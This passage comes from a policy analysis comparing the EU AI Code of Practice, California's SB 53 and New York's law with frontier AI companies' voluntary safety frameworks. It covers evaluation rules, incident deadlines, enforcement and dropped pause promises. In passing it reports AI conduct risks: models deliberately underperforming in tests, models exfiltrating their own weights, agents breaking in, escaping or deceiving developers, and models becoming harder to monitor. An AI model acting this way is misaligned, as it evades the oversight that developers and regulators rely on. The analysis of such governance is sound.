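- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. SB 53 does not list harmful manipulation as a cause of catastrophic risk.

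For each risk, the company gathers outside information, evaluates the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The Code therefore does not solve the problem that Bengio and colleagues identified in voluntary frameworks: nobody has a reliable way to link a capability to the harm it would cause.

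The rules on evaluations are stricter. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would, and guard against the model deliberately performing badly. They need suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model. The company chooses them, but they cannot depend on it financially or let it control their conclusions. The company can go without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older model it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. To meet the first condition, the model must, among other things, score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. If the company found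 nobody qualified, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its published disclosure rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

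Finally, the company decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The risk tiers it uses for this must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company also adds a safety margin in case its tests are weak or its safeguards fail. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations, and assess the risks again.

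The California legislature did not require a promise of this kind. The weakness of the Code's promise is that the signatory sets the tiers and also judges whether its model is safe enough. A company under pressure to release a model could choose a lenient tier, but it would have to justify that tier in a document that the regulator reads.

### Mitigations and the Model Report

The fifth commitment concerns safety mitigations. The company can choose which to use, such as filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests or limiting access to vetted users. The mitigations must hold up against people who try to get around them.

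The sixth commitment, on security, is more specific. SB 53 lets a developer decide which attackers to defend against, but a signatory must at least prepare for non-state groups and insiders. The Code describes the non-state group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million for the operation and existing tools for major attacks. It also counts AI models as possible insiders, so the listed measures include isolated environments that reduce the risk of a model copying its own weights out of the company. A signatory can replace a listed measure with one that achieves the same objective. The commitment does not apply if anyone can already download a more capable model.

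The company then explains its decision to the regulator in a Safety and Security Model Report. A system card might cover some of the same ground, but the Model Report must contain several things that companies do not always publish:

- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation
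- reports from external evaluators where they are available, or the reason why no evaluator took part
- the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, including the use of other AI models

The random samples let an official see what a model did in a test instead of relying on the company's summary. Five samples will not reveal a rare failure, but the AI Office can ask for more.

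### Responsibility and incident reports

Under the eighth commitment, a signatory assigns responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company. In one accepted arrangement, a board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks they create. Another executive, who does not run research or products, monitors those risks, and an internal auditor or similar person checks that the system works. The company must also provide enough staff, money and computing power, and encourage employees to challenge decisions.

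The ninth commitment sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| Incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
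| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The Code's list of reportable incidents is broader than California's, which includes the theft of model weights only if someone is hurt. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fit the Code's five-day category even without proof that the model had deceived its developer.

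### One model from notification to market

Suppose a signatory called Larkfield is training its first model with systemic risk. It notifies the Commission on 6 September 2027 and plans to release the model on 15 November. It must confirm its Framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the release, so its deadline is 4 October, the earlier of the two dates.

| Date | What happens | What the AI Office receives |
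|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2027 | Larkfield reports that its model meets the Act's test for systemic risk | The notification |
| 4 October 2027 | Larkfield confirms its Framework | The full, unredacted Framework within five business days, by 11 October |
| 15 November 2027 | Larkfield releases the model | The Model Report, by the day of release |
| 12 January 2028 | Larkfield learns that a customer used the model to break into a hospital's records | An initial incident report by 17 January, then updates and a final report |
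| 15 May 2028 | The model is still one of Larkfield's most capable, and its abilities have changed since the last report | An updated Model Report |

Larkfield invites applications from external evaluators in September, and those it chooses test the model from 11 October to 5 November. They find that, without its safeguards, the model can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen. This puts the model in a tier that requires stronger protections under Larkfield's Framework. The company adds a filter that blocks requests for this kind of help, tests whether people can get around it, and repeats the assessment. It then decides that the remaining risk is acceptable and releases the model.

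The AI Office has had the Framework for five weeks by then, but it may not see the evidence about this particular model until the day of release. Larkfield could send a shorter interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later, if the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The office does not have to approve anything before the release. If the evaluators' finding worried its staff, they would probably have to act after customers had started using the model, unless Larkfield had told them earlier.

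### What the public sees

Most of these documents go only to the regulator, which must keep them confidential. Under the tenth commitment, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that the Code classes as "similarly safe or safer".

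In the example, a member of the public might read that Larkfield found a biological risk and added a filter, but not how often the filter failed. An outside group comparing Larkfield's conduct with its promises, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI, would have only the summary, unless another law such as SB 53 required the company to publish its framework. The EU therefore relies more on expert officials than on outside readers.

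Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel through which people who work with model providers can alert those officials, and a separate one for companies that build products on someone else's model. The general complaints form does not cover the duties of model providers, so an ordinary user could not use it to complain that a company had ignored its Framework.

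### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a provider to correct a failing, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of its turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million.

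An order to withdraw a model could cost more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the data-protection company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

The office began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler is probably right, since his firm represents providers before the office. One set of requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. All the leading companies answered the safety questions, according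 to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, and the office was still analysing the replies in November.

The break-ins by AI agents over the summer led the AI Office to ask more pointed questions. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews article. On 6 November the office asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

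Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists why the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again about AI incidents. Both companies had reported incidents, but the AI Office still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). This is a serious problem for the Code's incident rules, because a five-day deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident does little if the company never notices it.

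It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that its research exemption excludes testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also say that current rules do not apply to the testing phase and call this a gap in the law, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that, although the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, the Act takes effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

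Under the Commission's reading, it could act over Hugging Face, but it would have to wait for an escape before dealing with an unsafe test. The Code covers more, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to manage risks throughout a model's development. That promise may not help the Commission in court, however, if the Act itself does not cover testing. The lawyers' argument is strongest for the unreleased model in OpenAI's July test, because a model already on sale is harder to describe as research.

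Some press reports call the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic an investigation. Virkkunen described such requests as the first step and said investigations could follow, which suggests that the Commission had not opened a formal one by 9 November. The Commission does not appear to have announced a model evaluation, a corrective order or a fine under these rules by early December.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to go much further. In October it employed about 125 people across all its AI work, which Benifei thinks is far too few. After US export control orders, the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the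 EU to build the capacity to check what developers report, because the most demanding duties still rely on the companies' own declarations.

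## What the laws add to voluntary frameworks and what they leave out

Most of the Californian, New York and EU requirements have counterparts in documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published voluntarily. The table compares each regime's requirements with those companies' frameworks and related practices in 2025, before SB 53 applied.

| Element | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025 | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
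|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Anthropic had AI Safety Levels, OpenAI had High and Critical ratings, and Google DeepMind had a numerical threshold for cyberattacks | Describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds | Set measurable tiers, at least one of them above the model's level |
| Halt or pause promises | Anthropic promised to pause development unilaterally, and OpenAI to halt work on a Critical model; Google had signed the Seoul commitments | No rule | Proceed only if the company judges the risks acceptable |
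| Internal use | OpenAI promised extra safeguards for some models it used heavily in-house | Describe how the developer manages the risk, and send the state regular summaries | Apply the same judgement of acceptable risk to use as to sale |
| Weight security | All three reported tighter security for models that might help make biological weapons | Describe practices for unreleased weights | Defend against at least insiders and non-state groups |
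| Outside assessment | Each company decided when to use it | Describe the approach, and report how far outsiders took part | Use independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Governance | Anthropic described an executive risk officer; OpenAI had an internal Safety Advisory Group | Describe internal practices | Assign responsibility at every level of the company |
| Change control | Companies could change the text without giving a reason | Publish a material change and a justification within 30 days | Log every update, and give it to the AI Office within five business days |
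| Publication | All three published by choice | Publish the framework, with limited redactions | Give the regulator the full text; publish a summary where necessary |

### Firms that had published little

Voluntary frameworks cover only the companies that choose to adopt them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025 and 12 that had published a framework. Quality also varied. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), an advocacy group's report card, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for their safety frameworks, xAI and Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba an F.

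The state laws have so far brought in few new companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five were already on METR's list. IBM and Samsung, which signed in Seoul but were not on the list, are well above the revenue limit, but would have to publish a framework only if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The same is true of Alibaba, and California might struggle to collect a penalty from a company based in China. The EU rules cover more developers because they have a lower computing threshold and no revenue test, although the public may see only a summary of what those developers write.

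The laws probably had more effect on companies that had published thin frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws contributed, but these companies were also releasing more dangerous models, which would have given them reason to revise their frameworks anyway.

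xAI's changes are easier to trace to the law. It had called its August 2025 document a Risk Management Framework. On 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", a title close to the statutory term, and wrote near the top: "This FAIF complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act". The August version could not have contained that sentence, because Governor Newsom signed the act in late September. The December text also states that it covers "catastrophic risks", the category on which the statute depends. The next version followed in June 2026, about a month before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. In it, xAI (2026) added a footnote crediting some of its terminology to the EU Code's safety and security chapter.

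These edits show that xAI's lawyers or policy staff read the laws closely, but not that its engineers changed how they test or protect models, which is harder to learn from a published document.

### Internal use, reasons for changes and false statements

Companies had written least about the risks of models they use internally. Stelling and colleagues found that plans for preventing a loss of control remained "vastly underdeveloped" in the 12 frameworks they assessed, and that companies usually described open research questions instead of protections. California now requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use and to send the state summaries of their assessments. New York will require the same from January 2027. Developers without a good plan will still have to describe their approach, and the state can compare that description with the summaries it later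 receives.

The duty to justify changes helps outsiders judge whether a company has adapted a promise to new evidence or weakened it, which Stelling and colleagues point out is hard to tell without a change log and reasons. The state laws require companies to publish a justification, but only for material modifications. The EU Code requires a version number, a date and an explanation for every update, however small, but these go to officials. Journalists will therefore learn more from the Californian rule, while the AI Office will see small changes that could add up to a large one.

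SB 53's ban on false statements partly overlaps with existing law. California is already suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which long predates SB 53, over allegedly misleading assurances. The new ban makes such cases simpler because it applies specifically to statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with a framework, and it carries a much higher maximum penalty per violation.

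### Enforcement and a shared record of incidents

The laws add outside enforcement, which no company could have created by writing a better framework. California's Attorney General can now seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own promises, and New York's will be able to from 1 January 2027. The European Commission can already fine developers for breaching the AI Act.

The laws also begin to pool information that each company used to keep to itself. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers and members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies'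 names removed. New York's annual reports will start in 2028 and must also include any changes to the law that the regulator recommends.

A developer could learn from these reports about a kind of failure it has not yet seen in its own models. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and leaves out most near misses, which may limit how useful the reports are.

### The promise to stop

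The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Neither state legislature enacted an equivalent requirement. A developer must describe how it reviews its assessments and mitigations before a release, but it can release the model even if it finds the risk high. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly points out that a company that identifies a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already on sale has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

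The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. An amending bill repealed the article containing this ban, so it never took effect (New York State Senate, 2026). California's vetoed SB 1047 also contained a prohibition on deployment, according to Stanford Law School's comparison.

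A developer can still write a promise to halt into its framework, and the promise is enforceable for as long as it stays there. Suppose a framework rules out releasing any model that can help a novice grow a pathogen unless the company's safeguards block 99% of attempts to get that help. The company trains such a model, and its safeguards block only 90%. Releasing the model would break the framework and risk a penalty of up to $1 million in California. But the company can release it lawfully if it first lowers the threshold to 90%, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. It could also delete the promise, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its promise to pause unilaterally.

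Deleting the promise from the framework might breach the Seoul commitments, but nobody can enforce those. However, if the company's executives kept telling the public afterwards that they honoured the commitments, California's Attorney General could argue that they were misleading people about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

The missing rule on pausing matters less if the companies' promises were already weak, and many were. Most companies hedged on when they would pause and, according to Stelling and colleagues, did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow. OpenAI's promise to halt work on a Critical model lasts only until it has "specified" adequate protections. A law that copied these promises would have had the same gaps, but a legislature could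 have written a clearer rule. A commitment to pause is also the safety measure that a company under commercial pressure is least likely to keep voluntarily.

### The same decision under the EU Code

If the company with the 90% safeguards has signed the EU Code, deleting the promise from its Framework would not release it from the obligation, because the Code lets a signatory proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Samwald and colleagues also require the company to act when it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, so it cannot wait until a test shows that the risk is already unacceptable.

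To release the model, the company would have to decide that blocking 90% of attempts is enough. It would have to justify that figure in its Framework and leave a safety margin in case people outside the laboratory find better ways around the safeguards. It would then have to explain in the Model Report why it decided to proceed. The AI Office would receive all of this, including a log showing that the company had lowered the figure from 99%.

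The company makes the judgement itself, so it could still do the paperwork and release the model. But officials would have some grounds to object. The Code requires a state-of-the-art Framework, and its drafters wrote that every measure should be interpreted in light of the aim to assess and reduce systemic risk. A figure lowered to match one model's results would be hard to defend. The Seoul promise also relied on thresholds that companies chose for themselves, so the Code nearly preserves that promise, and it lets a regulator challenge how a company applies it.

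A signatory could also leave the Code. It would then have only the AI Act's shorter list of duties, which require it to assess and reduce systemic risks but give no procedure for deciding whether to proceed. The Commission could still restrict or withdraw the model, a power that SB 53 gives to no official.

### Minimum standards, audits and emergencies

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that nothing in SB 53 would stop a large company from writing that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The statute's text probably does allow this, though a company that published such a sentence would invite bad press and perhaps a new law. A company could avoid that reaction by writing a page of general principles under each of the ten headings.

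Brookings describes California's definition of catastrophic risk as creating a duty of care that courts can evaluate, but the law's text does not support this. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but it put no such duty in the sections that developers must obey. The penalty provision covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow a developer's own framework. The legislature did instruct courts to interpret the act liberally, which might help the Attorney General when a developer's promise is ambiguous, but would hardly let a judge add a safety standard that the legislature left out.

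Both states also dropped independent audits. An earlier version of California's bill would have required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. According to the State Assembly's analysis of that version, legislators set the audits to begin in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. New York's final act also lacks the audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that without audits, the state will act only in fairly egregious cases.

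SB 53 also gives California officials no power to order a model shut down in an emergency. If a developer warned them that it was losing control of a model, they would have to find that power in another law.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company that built a model for a federal agency under strict secrecy terms might therefore be able to withhold some of what it would otherwise publish. The exception is limited to the conflict, so the law would still cover the company's commercial models.

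### Do the laws only codify existing practice?

Brookings argues that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies "already claim to follow", and that the law does more to put companies on an equal footing than to create new duties. It adds that Anthropic endorsed the final bill and said the requirements largely matched its existing practices. The legislature's findings partly support Brookings's view.

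The claim is largely right about the contents of a Californian framework. Thresholds, mitigations and security for model weights all appeared in voluntary documents before 2026, and the statute sets no required level for any of them. Voluntary promises can also go further than the law. For example, the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, which neither state requires.

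But "existing practice" was a low standard. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement and on a demanding comparison with much older industries. They also measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what the companies did. Even so, the gap between the median and 54% shows that a law could have required far more of most companies without requiring anything new to the industry.

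The Future of Life Institute found that the fuller frameworks of 2026 still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. California's SB 53 requires none of these, so a developer can omit them and still comply. Companies seem to have responded more readily to the topics the law lists than to outside criticism.

The claim is much weaker for the EU. When the Code appeared, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that it would shift companies towards safer practices, and the Code does demand more on governance than most companies had written down. One arrangement it accepts includes a separate risk executive and internal auditors. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment of 12 companies, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on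 internal audit. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, while most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed.

The Code's drafters also tried to keep it from being tied to the practices of 2025. In a sample framework, METR (2025) interprets the Code as requiring developers to "meet and exceed" best practices, so if one developer adopts a better method and others accept it, signatories are supposed to improve on it. No one has yet tested whether the AI Office could hold a company to a standard that keeps changing.

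California and New York require developers to have a framework that covers certain topics, but developers can change almost everything else in it. Calling this codification is therefore partly misleading, because the laws do not preserve the practices that companies had adopted by 2025. A developer could weaken every threshold it published that year and still comply, as long as it explained each material change and followed the revised framework.

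## Whether binding duties make frameworks vaguer

A developer that must follow its own framework can reduce its obligations by wording the framework more loosely. Neither California nor New York rewards precise commitments, and California does not penalise vague ones if the framework covers the ten required topics. The laws could therefore leave the public with less informative frameworks than companies used to write voluntarily.

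### What a precise promise costs

A developer could promise that an outside laboratory will test every model above its biological threshold before release. It could instead make a vaguer promise of outside testing "as appropriate", and a breach would be much harder to prove.

Let p be the chance that the developer breaks the precise promise in a given year, and d the chance that the breach then comes to light. If it does, the developer pays a fine F and legal costs L, and suffers a loss of reputation R. Its expected cost for the year is p × d × (F + L + R). Let B be the precise promise's value to the developer, which might come from customers trusting it more, or from safety staff being able to point to it when a product team wants to hurry. Assume for simplicity that a vague promise has no costs or benefits. The developer then gains from precision if B is greater than the expected cost.

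Nobody has measured these quantities, so the figures below are illustrative. In this example, p is 10%, d is 25%, B is $900,000, and the state sues whenever a breach becomes known.

| Situation | Cost if the breach comes to light | Expected yearly cost | Better choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal duty | $30 million in lost reputation | $750,000 | Precise |
| Legal duty, counting only the fine | The same, plus a $1 million fine | $775,000 | Precise |
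| Legal duty, counting everything | The same, plus $5 million in legal costs and $10 million in extra bad publicity | $1,150,000 | Vague |

The fine adds only $25,000 a year, so it changes the developer's choice only if B is between $750,000 and $775,000. The lawsuit and the headlines that come with it add $375,000, which is nearly all of the added cost. For the fine alone to push this developer towards the vague sentence, it would have to exceed $6 million. New York's original maximum of $10 million for a first violation would have been enough, but the amended maximum of $1 million is not. Larger fines make developers keep the promises they have written, but they also discourage them from writing precise ones.

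The effect should differ from promise to promise. A developer that promises to publish a system card on release day might face only a 1% chance of a breach. Its expected cost would then be $115,000, low enough to make a precise promise worthwhile. Promises to pause development or to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing model weights are much riskier. If the laws make frameworks vaguer, the change should appear first in these riskier promises.

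The right to amend a framework also reduces the pressure to write vaguely, because a developer that expects to break a promise can lawfully drop it first. If doing so avoided six in ten of the likely breaches, p would fall to 4% and the expected cost to $460,000, and the precise sentence would again be worth writing. If legislators made frameworks harder to amend, to stop companies from backing out of promises, companies would probably make vaguer promises from the start.

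### What pushes developers towards precision

The ten required topics stop a developer from leaving out a subject, but a page of generalities can cover all ten. New York's requirement that developers describe their practices "in detail" could make vague wording costly from January 2027. If a vague framework carried a 5% yearly chance of a challenge costing the developer $16 million in penalties, legal fees and bad publicity, its expected cost would be $800,000 a year. The precise sentence would then be the better choice, since it is worth $900,000 and costs $1,150,000, a loss of only $250,000. This depends on New York's Attorney General being willing to bring such a case, which nobody can yet judge.

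The ban on false statements stops a company from pairing a vague framework with specific but untrue claims to customers. The company can still avoid the risk of breaking the ban by being vague everywhere, but it then loses any sales the specific claims would have brought in.

Signatories to the EU Code have stronger reasons to be precise. They must set measurable risk tiers, and the AI Office reads the unredacted text. A vague Framework could help the Commission argue that the company had not properly assessed its risks, which could lead to a fine based on turnover. But the public sees only a summary, so a signatory could give officials precise commitments and publish only general ones.

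Outside scrutiny pushes companies toward both firmer and vaguer wording. Stelling and colleagues, who scored frameworks at the research organisation SaferAI, give "we may consider" a lower mark than "we will". They argue that public scores can move companies that care about recruits and regulators, and that one company's firm promise weakens a rival's claim that such a promise is impractical. The Future of Life Institute also grades safety frameworks, as one of six areas in its index. These rankings raise B. A watchdog such as the Midas Project, which checks companies' conduct against what they have written, raises d, but mainly for companies that have written something definite.

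### How vague frameworks were before the laws applied

SaferAI's scores provide a baseline because they cover frameworks that companies wrote before January 2026. The researchers grouped their 65 criteria into four equally weighted areas and scored each framework on each criterion as 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A company got 0% for a criterion it never mentioned and 50% for one it addressed with decent information but important gaps. One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check any they disagree with.

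| Area | Highest score | Median of 12 companies | Score from copying the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%.

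xAI scored for its commitments even though, according to the same researchers, it released its Grok 4 model without the model card that its framework had led readers to expect. A company can also earn marks for having a threshold that it has set too high to be useful.

Frameworks were already vague before the duties became binding, which weakens the claim that the duties caused the vagueness. Most of the 12 companies hedged on when they would pause, and none defined the risk it would tolerate well enough to score 25%. Companies were most specific where engineers had established methods. A company that copied the best existing practice in each area would have scored 74% on securing model weights but 40% on safeguards against misuse. Some of the vagueness probably reflects ignorance about what works.

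### How the texts changed

Several developers have revised their frameworks since early 2025. The table counts the changes that weakened their promises. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI come from Stelling and colleagues' list of revisions that lowered scores, so they leave out passages that became firmer.

| Developer and versions | Promises that became optional or disappeared | Other weakening |
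|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 2: outside testing of safeguards, and immediate notice to law enforcement | "Would" became "may" in several places |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0, 2025 | 1: updating safety cases, the arguments that a model is acceptably safe | 3 passages became less specific, and 1 new clause allows for risk relative to competitors |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | 1: the promise to pause unilaterally | Safety goals became public targets that do not bind the company |

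Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020 to 2024 pace. Version 3.0 instead used the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". An outsider could have checked whether a named council had met, but would struggle to identify the body that the new phrase refers to.

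Both 2025 revisions loosened company frameworks before SB 53 imposed a state duty to comply. The companies may still have been preparing for that duty. California's legislators were debating SB 53 when xAI published its August text, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began that month. A developer that expects the law to bind it has reason to loosen its promises early, so simply comparing texts from before and after 1 January 2026 would miss some of the effect.

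OpenAI and xAI also published new texts around or after that date, but their changes are harder to classify as firmer or looser. xAI adopted the vocabulary of the Californian law in December 2025. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework, including the sentence it had called "ambiguous" in its dispute with the Midas Project. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond those requirements. A promise can therefore remain precise in a document that the company does not offer for compliance with the law.

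Counting verbs can also make a framework look firmer than it is. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's own planned mitigations for four levels of capability. Ten of the sentences and bullet points in that plan contain "we will", and three express an expectation but explicitly do not guarantee it. But four of the ten closely match goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the policy describes as "not hard commitments". A useful count has to record both how a company phrased each sentence and whether it treats the sentence as binding.

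### Why Anthropic dropped its pause promise

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 did. The timing fits the theory that legal exposure leads companies to drop precise promises.

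Anthropic gave other reasons in its policy, arguing that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and writes of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, it makes some commitments that apply only if it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

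Anthropic (2026) also admitted in its announcement that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company added that the strictest security standard in a study by the research organisation RAND is "currently not possible" for a company acting alone, and that politicians had shifted their focus from safety to competitiveness.

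The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. A commenter in a LessWrong thread, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued more narrowly that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others accepted similar rules, it could have said so in the original text, but it wrote a policy that read as unconditional.

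Legal exposure probably played a small part in Anthropic's decision to weaken its pause promise. The company had published a separate compliance document in December 2025 and describes version 3.0 of its policy as voluntary, so breaking the promise might not have breached the duty to comply. Some exposure remained, because the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" and the ban on misleading statements covers public claims outside the compliance document. The company also declines in a footnote to adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk, so whoever drafted the policy was thinking about SB 53. Anthropic's silence about legal motives proves nothing, because a company has little reason to announce that it weakened a promise for fear of lawsuits.

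The rest of the policy fits the company's stated reasons better. A company acting mainly on legal advice would probably avoid new obligations, but Anthropic promised to publish detailed Risk Reports every three to six months and to submit them to outside reviewers in some circumstances. Later versions tightened some of these rules. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. It also replaced one completed Roadmap goal with more detailed ones. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

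Anthropic removed the promise that was most expensive to keep, as the model predicts, but competition alone would have made that promise expensive. For a developer whose rivals release a model every few months, a long pause could cost far more than any penalty under SB 53. The Roadmap is a more likely example of legal caution. Anthropic says it borrowed the idea of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets from the transparency laws it has supported, but the label also protects the company if it misses a target.

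### What happened to privacy policies

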